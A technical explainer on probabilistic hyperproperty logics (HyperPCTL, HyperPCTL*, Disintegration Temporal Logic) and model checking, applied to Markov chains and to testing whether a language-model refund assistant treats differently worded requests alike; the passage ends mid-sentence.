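# Probabilistic hyperproperty logics and statistical model checking for language models and other random sequence generators

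## Random runs and properties that compare them

A probabilistic hyperproperty is a requirement on a random system that compares the probabilities of several runs, so no single run can meet or break it. The original examples come from computer security, where the probability of each public output should not depend on the secret a program holds. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves or refutes statements about how systems behave, have developed logics for writing such requirements and two ways of deciding whether a system meets them. Model checking computes the answer from a complete description of the system. Statistical model checking samples runs and gives an answer with a stated probability of error. Language models are also random systems, since they draw their text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and many of the requirements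 people have for them are comparisons, such as that a request should get the same treatment however it is worded.

### Markov chains and the probability operator

The usual model of a random system is the discrete-time Markov chain. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, define it by a set of states, an initial state, a table of the probabilities of moving between states in one step, and a labelling. The labelling assigns states atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no labels such as "refund approved". The probabilities out of each state sum to 1. A state where the system stops gets a transition back to itself, so every run in the model is infinite. The next state depends only on the present state.

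A path is an infinite sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. Its trace is the corresponding sequence of labels. The probability that a run begins with a given finite path is the product of the probabilities of the path's steps.

The lecture slides of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, contain a chain small enough to work through by hand. From its start state the system moves to a state with the label *try*. From there it succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01, and stays in *try* with probability 0.01. Four temporal operators describe what happens along a path of this chain:

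- **Next**, X: the formula X *try* holds on a path if the very next state has the label *try*. Here every path from the start has this property.
- **Until**, U: ¬*fail* U *succ* holds if the path reaches success at some point and has not passed through failure before it.
- **Eventually**, F: F *succ* holds if the path reaches success now or later, whatever happens on the way.
- **Always**, G: G ¬*fail* holds if no state on the path has the label *fail*.

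(Some authors write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.)

How likely is success without a failure first? Call the probability x, starting from *try*. The system either succeeds at once or stays where it is and faces the same odds again, so x = 0.98 + 0.01x, which gives x = 98/99, or about 0.9899. A model checker sets up one such equation for each undecided state and solves them together. PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, puts the result into a formula by means of an operator P with a threshold:

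`P≥0.98 [ ¬fail U succ ]`

This holds in the start state but would not hold with a threshold of 0.99. The temporal operator also matters. If a failed system returns to the start and tries again, F *succ* has probability 1, while the until formula still has probability 98/99.

### The text so far as a state

A language model can be treated as a Markov chain if the state is the whole text so far, since the next token depends on all of that text and not just on the last word. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) does this for any model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens, the longest text it can take in. Each state is a sequence of 1 to K tokens, so there are T + T² + … + T^K states. Each step appends one token with the probability that the model assigns to it. The paper's toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, has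 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Once the window is full, each step also drops the oldest token, so the chain moves only among the T^K full windows.

So the chain is finite, but too large to write out. With a fixed prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possible states after one token and 100,000², or ten billion, after two. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transition probabilities at about 10^9632. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) gives a smaller estimate, T·b^(K−1), where T is the vocabulary size, K is the number of tokens, and b is the much smaller number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. If b were 10, two tokens would lead to a million states instead of ten billion. This number still grows exponentially, and it leaves out the senseless continuations, which a model normally gives a small but non-zero probability.

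In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) nevertheless ran a model checker on language models by shrinking the chain. At each step, their tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a cumulative probability α and at most k of them, and sends the remaining probability to a single dead-end state. For the opening "The player won because", they computed the probability that Mistral-7B would produce male-leaning text within five tokens. With α = 0.8 and k = 15, the chain had about 255,000 states, and the computation took more than thirteen hours and gave a probability of 0.0365.

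The value 0.0365 is exact only for the reduced chain. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps can leave as little as 0.8⁵, about a third, of the total, or less if the fifteen-token cap is reached before 80%. For the full model, 0.0365 is therefore best read as a lower bound.

Gross and colleagues also replaced "player" with near-synonyms and reran the computation for each. "Athlete" and "champ" led to male-leaning text clearly more often than "contestant" and "jock". One might want to turn such a finding into a requirement, but PCTL can't express it because its P operator only compares a probability with a fixed number. The researchers had to compute one number per prompt and compare the numbers outside the logic.

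### Properties of one run and properties of many

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, worked out the general theory of requirements that relate runs to each other. They treat a system as the set of all its traces. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it when every one of its traces is in the set, so each trace can be checked on its own. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, or equivalently a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when the system's set of traces is one of them.

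The requirement that the mean response time in each run be below one second is a trace property. If the mean is instead taken over all runs, the requirement becomes a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are.

The central example of a hyperproperty is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer formulated in 1982. It requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what users without that access can observe. No test that examines one run at a time can determine whether a program satisfies it, as programs with one secret bit h and one public bit l show. The programs `l := 0` and `l := 1` are both secure, since neither uses h. Together they have four possible runs, which cover every combination of h and l. A test that examines single runs and accepts both programs must therefore accept all four combinations, so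 it also accepts every run of `l := h`, which publishes the secret.

Two runs show that `l := h` leaks its secret, one with secret 0 and output 0 and the other with secret 1 and output 1. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if k finite runs are enough to expose any violation of a requirement, one can check it as an ordinary safety property ("this never happens") of k copies of the system side by side. Verification researchers call this construction self-composition.

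Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, built a logic around such tuples of runs. HyperLTL starts from linear temporal logic, which applies X, U, F and G to a single trace and involves no probabilities, and adds quantifiers over traces: ∀π for "every trace π" and ∃π for "some trace π". Each atomic proposition carries the name of the trace it belongs to. With *in* and *out* for the public input and output, noninterference becomes

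`∀π ∀π′ . G(in_π ↔ in_π′) → G(out_π ↔ out_π′)`

The formula means that any two runs with the same public inputs throughout also have the same public outputs throughout, whatever the secrets were. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) gives it in essentially this form. Other authors call close variants of it observational determinism, because the program has to look deterministic to anyone who sees only the public inputs and outputs.

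This requirement is strict. Ahmadian and Torfah point out that even a plain password checker violates it, since the checker reveals whether a guess was right. Clarkson and colleagues handle that case in HyperLTL by adding a premise to the formula, so that it compares two runs only if their password guesses were both correct or both wrong.

### When the runs are random

A random program can violate the formula above without leaking anything. For example, a program that ignores its secret and publishes the result of a fair coin toss violates it, because two runs with the same public input can give different results. Testing a language model against the formula at ordinary sampling settings would likewise turn up a violation within minutes, but that violation would not be evidence of a leak.

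One might try asking for less. Generalized noninterference, in the version that Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes in HyperLTL, lets outputs vary and asks only that every public behaviour remain *possible* under every secret:

`∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ . G((h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (in_π′ ↔ in_π″) ∧ (out_π′ ↔ out_π″))`

For any two runs π and π′, there must be a run with the secret input of π and the public input and output of π′. The coin-tossing program meets this condition, but so do programs that leak a great deal about the secret input.

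*HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) uses a classic example with two threads. One thread counts a secret number h down to zero and then sets l to 2. The other sets l to 1. A scheduler tosses a fair coin to pick which thread takes the next step, and an observer sees the final value of l. That value is 1 only if the counting thread finishes before the other thread starts. If each loop test, decrement and assignment takes one step, the counting thread needs 2h + 2 steps, so the probability of a final 1 is (1/2)^(2h+2), which is 1/4 for h = 0, 1/16 for h = 1 and 1/4096 for h = 5. Both final values are possible for every h, so the program satisfies generalized noninterference with respect to the final value of l. But an observer who can repeat the run a few dozen times will easily tell h = 0 from h = 5.

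Requiring equal outputs thus condemns the harmless coin, and requiring equal possibilities clears the leaking threads. What separates the two programs is the probability of each output given the secret, and the requirement has to be about that. Probabilistic noninterference is the result: starting states that look the same to the public must give every public trace the same probability. HyperPCTL turns this into a formula. (All of this assumes that chance alone drives the system. If an adversary controls the thread scheduler, say, the right model is a Markov decision process, in which some steps are choices.)

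One bad pair of runs proves that a deterministic program violates a property. If the program is random, a pair of differing outputs is little evidence of a violation, so someone who can only sample has to compare frequencies and accept some risk of error.

### Two phrasings of a refund request

Suppose that a shop's assistant, a language model, decides refund requests. Each request ends in approval, refusal or escalation to a human. A customer can describe one and the same case in two ways, phrasing A and phrasing B, and the assistant's decisions have these probabilities:

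| | Approve | Refuse | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Phrasing B | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The Markov chain for this example has two starting states, one for each phrasing, and three final states, labelled *approve*, *refuse* and *escalate*. Each label covers a huge number of token sequences, such as all the ways of wording an approval. The phrasing corresponds to the secret in noninterference, since it may vary but the visible decision should not depend on it.

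Although the numbers are invented, the situation occurs in practice. In *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of retail cases with ambiguous shop policies, language model agents choose between refunds, denials and escalation. In all four models tested, agents with a "direct" persona denied the most requests and agents with a "very helpful" persona the fewest. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a much starker case, in which a guest wants money back from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The model approved this request in six of six decisions when given one set of similar past cases, and in none of six when given another. The request was the same each time, and neither set showed how the past cases had ended.

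An assistant can be insensitive to wording without being good, since one that refuses everybody also treats all phrasings alike. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of decisions on consumer complaints, therefore includes control edits that change a complaint's facts but keep as much of its wording as possible, for example by multiplying every dollar amount by ten.

The refund assistant treats the two phrasings alike if each outcome's probability may differ by up to 0.05, but not if the probabilities must be equal, since 0.70 is not 0.66. Someone has to choose the tolerance, because the logic only provides a way to write it down.

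Two independent answers to the same phrasing, A, agree with probability 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.54. A customer who tries A, then B, and gets different decisions therefore has no good reason to blame the wording.

The number of samples needed to show a difference depends on its size. In the hot-water case, six decisions on each side gave strong evidence. If the approval probability had been the same on both sides, and the decisions independent, a split of six to none in that direction would have had a probability of at most 0.5¹², or about 0.0002. Six decisions on each refund phrasing would yield 4.2 approvals on average for A and 3.96 for B, a difference too small to detect with so few samples. Even a hundred decisions on each would not reliably show it. The gap between the two observed approval rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.066, compared with a true gap of 0.04, and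 phrasing B would come out ahead in roughly a quarter of such experiments.

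## What HyperPCTL formulas mean and how they are checked on Markov chains

PCTL compares one probability with a fixed number. To compare two probabilities with each other, a formula has to mark which run each probability belongs to and treat probabilities as numbers. HyperPCTL, which Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour introduced in 2018, adds both features to PCTL.

### The language

A HyperPCTL formula starts with quantifiers over states, where ∀σ means "for every state σ of the chain" and ∃σ means "for some state σ". HyperLTL quantifies over whole traces, but in a random system a single infinite trace often has probability zero. A HyperPCTL quantifier therefore picks only the state where a run starts, and the formula uses the probability that a random run from that state has a given property.

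As in HyperLTL, each atomic proposition carries the name of its run, so *approve*_σ is true when the run that began in σ is currently in a state with the label *approve*. The temporal operators are those of PCTL, including a version of U with a time window, U[k₁,k₂], for "between k₁ and k₂ steps from now". The expression P(φ) stands for the probability that φ holds. Formulas can add, subtract and multiply such probabilities, mix them with rational constants, and compare the results. The grammar has no division, but a ratio such as P(φ₁)/P(φ₂) ≤ 3 can be rewritten as P(φ₁) ≤ 3 · P(φ₂). A short example is

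`∀σ ∃σ′ . P(F a_σ) = P(F b_σ′)`

which holds if for every state there is some state from which the system reaches b with the same probability as it reaches a from the first.

The quantifiers range over all states, including those in the middle of a run. To restrict a formula to starting states, one gives them a label such as *init* and puts that label in a premise.

### Running copies side by side

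The semantics rests on self-composition. A formula with n quantifiers refers to n copies of the chain, and a state of the combined system is a list of n ordinary states, one for each copy. The probability of a combined step is the product of the probabilities of the individual steps. Dobe, Ábrahám and colleagues (2022), in *Model Checking Hyperproperties for Markov Decision Processes*, describe the copies as experiments that start simultaneously and take their steps in sync, without any influence on each other. (They also extend the logic to systems with choices, and let the quantifiers range over different models.)

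Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate this with a chain of seven states, two of which have the label *init*. From the first initial state, the system goes to a state labelled a with probability 0.4, to a middle state with probability 0.2, and to a dead end with probability 0.4. From the second, it goes to a state labelled a with probability 0.3 and to the same middle state with probability 0.7. The middle state leads to a with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a dead end. The probability of reaching a is therefore

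- 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 from the first initial state, and
- 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 from the second.

So the chain satisfies

`∀σ ∀σ′ . (init_σ ∧ init_σ′) → P(F a_σ) = P(F a_σ′)`

although the two initial states behave quite differently on the way.

The product of this chain with itself has 7² = 49 states. When the two copies start in the two initial states, the probability that the first moves to a and the second moves to the middle state is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the probability that both move to a is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. These add up to 0.4, the probability that the first copy moves to a when it runs alone. A probability that concerns only one copy is therefore the same on the product as on the original chain.

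The product matters when one P covers several runs. For the refund assistant, P(F (*approve*_σ ∧ *approve*_σ′)) is the probability that a customer with phrasing A and a customer with phrasing B both get refunds, which is 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.462. Multiplying is correct only if the answers are independent, so the product would be the wrong model if, for example, both answers came from the same random seed.

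### The two threads in full

The program from the previous section comes from Smith (2003), *Probabilistic noninterference through weak probabilistic bisimulation*. One thread counts a secret h down to zero and then sets l to 2, while another sets l to 1. We can compute the program's output probabilities as a model checker would, with one equation for each state.

Let q_m be the probability that l ends up as 1 when the counting thread has m steps left and the other thread has not run yet. If m = 0, the counting thread has finished and the other thread writes last, so q₀ = 1. Otherwise the scheduler tosses its coin. With probability 1/2 the counting thread takes a step, which leaves m − 1. With probability 1/2 the other thread sets l to 1 too early, and the counting thread will later overwrite it with 2. Hence

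`q_m = ½ · q_(m−1) + ½ · 0`

and q_m = (1/2)^m. The counting thread starts with 2h + 2 steps, so for h = 0 the final value is 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4, and for h = 5 the probabilities are 1/4096 and 4095/4096.

(The preprint by Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour has a misprint here. It gives h = 1 instead of h = 5 and a probability of 1/4096 for both outputs, which would not add up to 1.)

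The requirement that the secret should not affect the final output is

```
∀σ ∀σ′ . (init_σ ∧ init_σ′ ∧ h_σ ≠ h_σ′) →
    P(F (fin_σ ∧ (l=1)_σ)) = P(F (fin_σ′ ∧ (l=1)_σ′))
  ∧ P(F (fin_σ ∧ (l=2)_σ)) = P(F (fin_σ′ ∧ (l=2)_σ′))
```

The premise selects two starting states with different secrets, and the rest of the formula compares their probabilities of reaching each final value. The program violates the formula because two of the compared probabilities, 1/4 and 1/4096, are unequal.

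The formula needs the label *fin*, which marks states where both threads have finished, but the preprint's version omits it. Every run of this program sets l to 1 at some moment and to 2 at another, so without *fin* all four probabilities would be 1 whatever the secret, and the leaking program would pass. The same mistake is possible when writing such a requirement for a language model, for example if the assistant mentions a refusal in the middle of an answer that ends in approval.

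### Noninterference, privacy and causation as formulas

The general noninterference formula in the HyperPCTL paper compares single steps. With l now standing for a publicly visible label, it is

`∀σ ∀σ′ . (l_σ ∧ l_σ′) → P(X l_σ) = P(X l_σ′)`

Any two states labeled l must have the same probability of moving to a state labeled l in the next step. Because σ and σ′ range over all states, this requirement also applies at every later point where both runs are in states labeled l. When there are several labels, one groups the states into classes that should look alike, and any two states in the same class must have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each class. This condition is called probabilistic bisimulation, and the logic can express it too. States in the same class then satisfy the same PCTL formulas.

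Step-by-step comparison may be too strict. Suppose one secret makes a program wait one extra step before it publishes the same result as always. The probability of seeing the result in the next step is then 0 from one starting state and 1 from the other, although both runs eventually publish it with probability 1. Smith found ordinary bisimulation too strict about time for this reason, and proposed a weaker version that lets one chain run more slowly than the other. For the refund assistant, a formula with F seems better, because a longer apology before the decision is not unequal treatment. But F ignores delays, so such a formula would miss a secret that someone could infer by timing the program.

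Differential privacy allows a single database entry to influence the output only to a limited degree. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one entry and any set of outputs, the probability that the output is in the set with one database is at most e^ε times the probability with the other. In HyperPCTL, the two databases become two starting states, σ and σ′, and the inequality becomes P(F *out*_σ) ≤ e^ε · P(F *out*_σ′).

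Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour check this for a survey about an embarrassing or illegal activity. Each participant tosses a fair coin. After tails the participant answers truthfully. After heads, a second toss decides the answer, "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who did it say "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and people who didn't say "yes" with probability 1/4. With t for the truth and r for the response, the formula is

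```
∀σ ∀σ′ .
  ( ((t=n)_σ ∧ (t=y)_σ′) → P(F (r=n)_σ) ≤ 3 · P(F (r=n)_σ′) )
∧ ( ((t=y)_σ ∧ (t=n)_σ′) → P(F (r=y)_σ) ≤ 3 · P(F (r=y)_σ′) )
```

The factor 3 is e^(ln 3), so the survey is (ln 3)-differentially private. Each line compares the probability that one kind of person gives their truthful answer with the probability that the other kind gives the same answer. In both lines the inequality is 3/4 ≤ 3 × 1/4, and since the two sides are equal, no smaller ε would satisfy it. The formula leaves out the opposite comparisons, 1/4 ≤ 3 × 3/4, which hold easily. For a participant, the bound means that a "yes" can at most triple the odds that they did it. Somebody who put the chance at 10% before the answer would put it at 25% afterwards.

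Ratios and differences can rank the same gaps in opposite orders. Between the refund phrasings, approvals have the largest difference (0.70 against 0.66) but a ratio of only about 1.06. Escalations have the largest ratio, 1.2 (0.12 against 0.10). A requirement in the style of differential privacy limits ratios, so it is most sensitive to rare outcomes.

The third application is probabilistic causation, the idea that a cause c makes its effect e more likely. A formula for it is

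`∀σ ∀σ′ . (init_σ ∧ c_σ ∧ init_σ′) → P(F e_σ) > P(¬c_σ′ U e_σ′)`

The left side of the inequality is the probability of the effect from a starting state with the cause. The right side is the probability that the effect occurs without the cause occurring before it. (The published formula has "and" in place of the arrow and no *init* labels, so taken literally it would require every state of the chain to have the label c.) The quantifiers make this a demanding definition of cause. If c is smoking and e is lung cancer, every kind of smoker in the model must have a higher risk than every kind of non-smoker, so a single pair of a young smoker and an old, non-smoking asbestos worker could make the formula false.

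The formula may also accept a mere symptom as a cause. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, but a drop in air pressure is behind both. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour therefore add a condition to exclude any further factor that "screens off" the effect from the supposed cause. Their condition compares states that have the factor a and the cause c with states that have c. The usual test of screening off instead keeps a fixed and varies c, which HyperPCTL can express just as well:

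`∀σ ∀σ′ . (init_σ ∧ init_σ′ ∧ a_σ ∧ a_σ′ ∧ c_σ ∧ ¬c_σ′) → P(F e_σ) = P(F e_σ′)`

If this holds when a means low air pressure, the barometer makes no difference once the pressure is given. The model must include a starting state with low pressure and a barometer that failed to fall. Otherwise, no pair of states meets the premise and the formula is vacuously true.

The preprint also has a formula that limits how much information about a secret a program leaks.

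### Checking the refund assistant step by step

The requirement that both phrasings get the same treatment is

```
∀σ ∀σ′ . (init_σ ∧ init_σ′) →
    P(F approve_σ)  = P(F approve_σ′)
  ∧ P(F refuse_σ)   = P(F refuse_σ′)
  ∧ P(F escalate_σ) = P(F escalate_σ′)
```

The refund chain has five states, and its starting states, A and B, are labeled *init*. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's algorithm works from the innermost parts of the formula outward, marking the combined states where each part holds.

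1. **Build the product.** The formula has two quantifiers, so the algorithm forms all 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of states.
2. **Mark the atomic propositions.** *init*_σ holds in the ten pairs whose first entry is A or B, *approve*_σ′ in the five pairs whose second entry is the approval state, and so on. "And" and "not" then need only a look at the existing marks.
3. **Compute the probabilities.** For P(F *approve*_σ), every pair whose first run has already reached approval gets the value 1. Every pair from which the first run can no longer reach it gets 0. For the remaining pairs, the algorithm solves a system of linear equations, one for each pair, as for a PCTL formula. Here the solution is 0.70 if the first entry is A and 0.66 if it is B.
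4. **Evaluate the comparisons.** For the pair (A, B) the algorithm compares 0.70 with 0.66 and finds them unequal. The same happens for (B, A). The whole implication holds in the other 23 pairs: in (A, A) and (B, B) because the numbers are equal, and in the remaining 21 because at least one entry is not a starting state.
5. **Handle the quantifiers, innermost first.** For ∀σ′, a pair keeps its mark only if the implication holds for every possible second entry. All pairs that begin with A or B fail, which leaves 15. For ∀σ, the same must hold for every possible first entry, and no pair is left.

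A complete formula doesn't depend on any particular state, so at the end either all pairs have the mark or none do. Here none do, so the assistant violates the requirement.

The version with a tolerance replaces each equation by an inequality such as

`P(F approve_σ) − P(F approve_σ′) ≤ 0.05`

The grammar has no absolute value, but the formula doesn't require one because the quantifiers cover each pair in both orders. The differences are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, so the formula holds, though it would fail with a tolerance of 0.03. The same formula would work for a model with a hundred phrasings, which would have more states with the label *init*.

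Small changes in probabilities can break exact equality in other random systems too. In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) analyzed von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin out of a biased one, which tosses the coin twice, returns the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. The method is exactly fair if the bias never changes. When they let the bias vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss, their tool showed that the probabilities of the two outcomes could differ, but by no more than 0.05. The largest possible gap is about 0.042, which occurs when the bias is always 0.61 on the first toss of a pair and 0.59 on the second.

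The other temporal operators need less work in step 3. For X, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all steps into marked pairs. For U with a time window, it works backward from the target for a fixed number of steps, but the published pseudocode contains an error. It adds the probabilities of being at the target after exactly k₁ steps, after exactly k₁ + 1 steps, and so on up to k₂, so a run that reaches the target and stays there is counted several times. If a run starts at the target and stays there, the window from 0 to 1 gives a "probability" of 2. The usual PCTL procedure avoids this by counting each run once. In *Verifying pCTL Model Checking*, Hölzl and Nipkow (2012) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the algorithm behind PCTL checkers such as PRISM is sound and complete.

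### How the cost grows

For a chain of N states and a formula with n quantifiers, the product has N^n states. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour conclude that checking a fixed formula takes polynomial time in the size of the chain, since n is then a constant. But each additional quantifier multiplies the number of states in the product by N. For a chain of 1,000 states, the product has a million states with two quantifiers and a billion with three.

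They also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Researchers generally believe that the hardest of them take more than polynomial time. The proof uses a chain with just two states, each of which only loops back to itself, and gives one of them the label x. Choosing a state then amounts to choosing "true" or "false" for a variable. The logical puzzle "for every value of x₁ there is a value of x₂ that differs from it", for instance, becomes

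`∀σ₁ ∃σ₂ . ¬(x_σ₁ ↔ x_σ₂)`

Any such puzzle translates in the same way, and deciding such puzzles in general is a standard PSPACE-hard problem. The resulting formulas contain no P, so the difficulty comes from the quantifiers, not from probability.

In practice, most of the formulas in this section have two quantifiers, so the usual price is a square.

### The product for a language model

Squaring is not a problem for small chains. The 14-state toy language model of Zekri and colleagues has 28 possible steps, and its product with itself has 196 states and 784 possible steps.

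For a real model such as Mistral-7B, the reduced chain of Gross and colleagues has roughly 255,000 states for five tokens of text. Two chains of that size, one for each refund phrasing, would have 510,000 states together, and the HyperPCTL algorithm would turn them into 510,000², or about 260 billion, pairs. Storing one eight-byte probability for each pair would take about two terabytes. A refund decision with a sentence of explanation might have fifty tokens, which would require even more storage.

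Without the reduction, the numbers are too large to be practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ texts of five tokens and 10⁵⁰ pairs of them. The estimate in *Memory as a Markov Matrix* counts only sensible continuations, but the numbers are still large. With ten sensible continuations after each token, there are 10⁹ texts of five tokens and 10¹⁸ pairs. For fifty tokens, there are 10⁵⁴ texts and 10¹⁰⁸ pairs.

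Some requirements can be checked without self-composition. In the refund formula, each P concerns a single run, so one can compute 0.70 and 0.66 separately on the original chain and compare them. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses this approach for systems that include choices as well as chance. The tool solved a model with about 8 million states in under a minute and ran out of memory at about 27 million. Requirements that relate two runs step by step, for example that both visit a certain state at the same moments or not at all, still need self-composition.

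For the refund assistant, this trick avoids squaring the number of states, but the chain itself is still too large. There are a billion five-token texts, already far more than 27 million states. The five-state chain was easy to check only because the probabilities 0.70 and 0.66 were given, and each of those is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in which the assistant approves the request. We can't compute that sum exactly for a deployed model, but anyone with access to the assistant can estimate it by sending the request many times and counting the approvals.

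## Logics with probabilities over several paths, conditioning and worst cases

Anyone who samples an assistant gets whole runs, but HyperPCTL only has names for the states where runs start. Its grammar also forbids applying one temporal operator directly to another. Suppose the shop wants to know how often the assistant refuses a request and then approves it later in the same conversation, F (*refuse* ∧ F *approve*). In HyperPCTL the inner F needs a P of its own, and

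`P(F (refuse_σ ∧ P(F approve_σ) > 0.5))`

is a different quantity. It is the probability of reaching a refusal after which approval is still likely, whether or not the approval ever comes. Later logics lift this restriction and several others.

### HyperPCTL*: drawing one path after another

Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, designed HyperPCTL* for verification by sampling. Its variables π₁, π₂ and so on stand for whole paths, and each P carries the variables that it draws at random. Temporal operators nest freely, so the shop's requirement becomes

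`P^π [ F (refuse_π ∧ F approve_π) ] ≤ 0.01`

Formulas can also apply any elementary function to probabilities, including division and logarithms. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) later gave a simpler grammar that is equally expressive. Its formulas put the probabilities into a list and require the list to lie in some region, such as the set of pairs whose two entries differ by at most 0.05.

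A P operator with two path variables gives a joint probability over two independent paths. HyperPCTL can also express joint probabilities, but it can't keep one path fixed while drawing another, because an inner P redraws the path of every copy from that copy's current state. In HyperPCTL*, a path drawn by an outer P stays fixed, or "set in stone" (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025, *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*).

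For example, suppose two customers both use phrasing A, and approval has probability 0.70. Let R be the relation "the first gets a refund and the second doesn't".

- `P^(π₁,π₂)[R]` is the joint probability, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.
- `P^π₁[ P^π₂[R] > 0.25 ]` is 0.70. If the first customer gets a refund, the second misses out with probability 0.30, which is above 0.25. If the first gets none, R is impossible.
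- `P^π₂[ P^π₁[R] > 0.25 ]` is 0.30. The second customer has to miss out, and then the first gets a refund with probability 0.70.

So the order of drawing matters. A requirement that the outer probability exceed 0.5 holds in one order and fails in the other.

A joint probability is an average, so it can hide differences between individual paths. Compare an assistant that approves and refuses with probability 1/2 each with one whose three outcomes have probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For both, two answers agree with probability 1/2. With the first assistant, every customer has a 50% chance of getting the same decision on a second try. With the second, two thirds of customers have a 67% chance and the rest have a 17% chance. The nested formula `P^π₁[ P^π₂[agree] > 0.4 ]` distinguishes the two assistants, with a value of 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second.

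New paths can also branch off in the middle of an old one:

`P^π₁[ F ( P^(π₂,π₃)[disagree] > 0.3 )^π₁ ] > 0.1`

The π₁ after the inner bracket makes both new paths start from the current state of π₁. For a chat assistant, the formula means that more than 10% of conversations reach a point where two new continuations have a probability above 0.3 of leading to different decisions.

All paths start from one initial state by default, so the two refund phrasings have to enter the model as a random first step. This makes noninterference easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues put the condition inside the probability, which for the refund assistant would mean comparing

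`P^π₁[ X A_π₁ → F approve_π₁ ]` with `P^π₂[ X B_π₂ → F approve_π₂ ]`

An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so every run with the other phrasing counts as a success. If each phrasing has probability 1/2, the two values are 0.85 and 0.83, and the true gap of 0.04 shrinks to 0.02. With unequal shares, the values can differ even when the approval probabilities are equal. If 90% of customers used phrasing A and both phrasings led to approval with probability 0.70, the values would be 0.73 and 0.97. The ratio `P^π[X A_π ∧ F approve_π] / P^π[X A_π]` corrects this. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of ratio in their own formula for probabilistic causation.

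### Does HyperPCTL* contain HyperPCTL?

The paper states that in general HyperPCTL and HyperPCTL* "do not subsume each other", but Theorem 3, directly below, states that HyperPCTL* strictly subsumes HyperPCTL on Markov chains.

One half of the theorem is that HyperPCTL* can express more, and the proof points to nested until formulas. The other half has to deal with HyperPCTL's quantifiers over states, which HyperPCTL* lacks. The proof replaces them by a list. Suppose a HyperPCTL formula requires that from some state s, two runs satisfy a U a with probability above p. For a chain with N states, one adds a new initial state that leads to each of the N states with probability 1/N, and then writes one condition for each s, joined by "or":

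`P^(π₁,π₂)[ X (s_π₁ ∧ s_π₂ ∧ (a_π₁ U a_π₂)) ] > p/N²`

(The published threshold is p/N, which can't be right, because two independent paths both move to s with probability 1/N². In a chain of five states the left side is at most 0.04. For p = 0.5 the published threshold would be 0.1, so the formula could never hold.)

The argument shows that one can translate a HyperPCTL formula into HyperPCTL* for any given chain, after changing the chain and listing its states. It doesn't produce a single HyperPCTL* formula that works on chains of every size, as "subsumes" would normally imply. This may be why the other sentence denies that HyperPCTL* subsumes HyperPCTL. The translation also needs the additional initial state, because HyperPCTL can refer to states that are unreachable from the original initial state. In 2025, Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám described the relationship between these logics as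 "not fully understood yet".

For the refund assistant, little depends on this. Only starting states need to be on the list, and there are two of them.

### Disintegration Temporal Logic: conditioning on a history

A ratio can condition on one event, such as the choice of phrasing A. Over a long interaction, secrets may keep arriving, and a requirement then has to cover every possible history. Disintegration Temporal Logic (DTL), which Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, introduced in July 2026, has an operator for this. With h for the secret input, l for the public input and o for the public output, its noninterference formula is

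`P( G ( P(X o | [h,l,o]) = P(X o | [l,o]) ) ) = 1`

The square brackets mean the history of these variables up to now. At every step, learning the secret history must not help someone who already knows the public history to predict the next output. In a customer service chat, h could be internal notes about how valuable the customer is, which the assistant retrieves during the chat, while l and o are the two sides of the visible conversation.

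Two small programs show why the formula needs the history. The first ignores its initial secret, but receives a new random secret bit at every step and publishes it two steps later. Its output looks like fair coin tosses from every starting state, so it passes a test that only varies the initial secret, although it leaks all the later secret bits. The second program publishes each *public* input two steps later, which is harmless. It fails the step-by-step HyperPCTL formula because two states with the same current labels may be about to publish different bits. Adding labels for the program's memory could fix this. The DTL formula rejects the first program and accepts the second.

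Without square brackets, the condition covers a variable's entire infinite history, including its future. Carelli and Finkbeiner use this for systems in a random environment:

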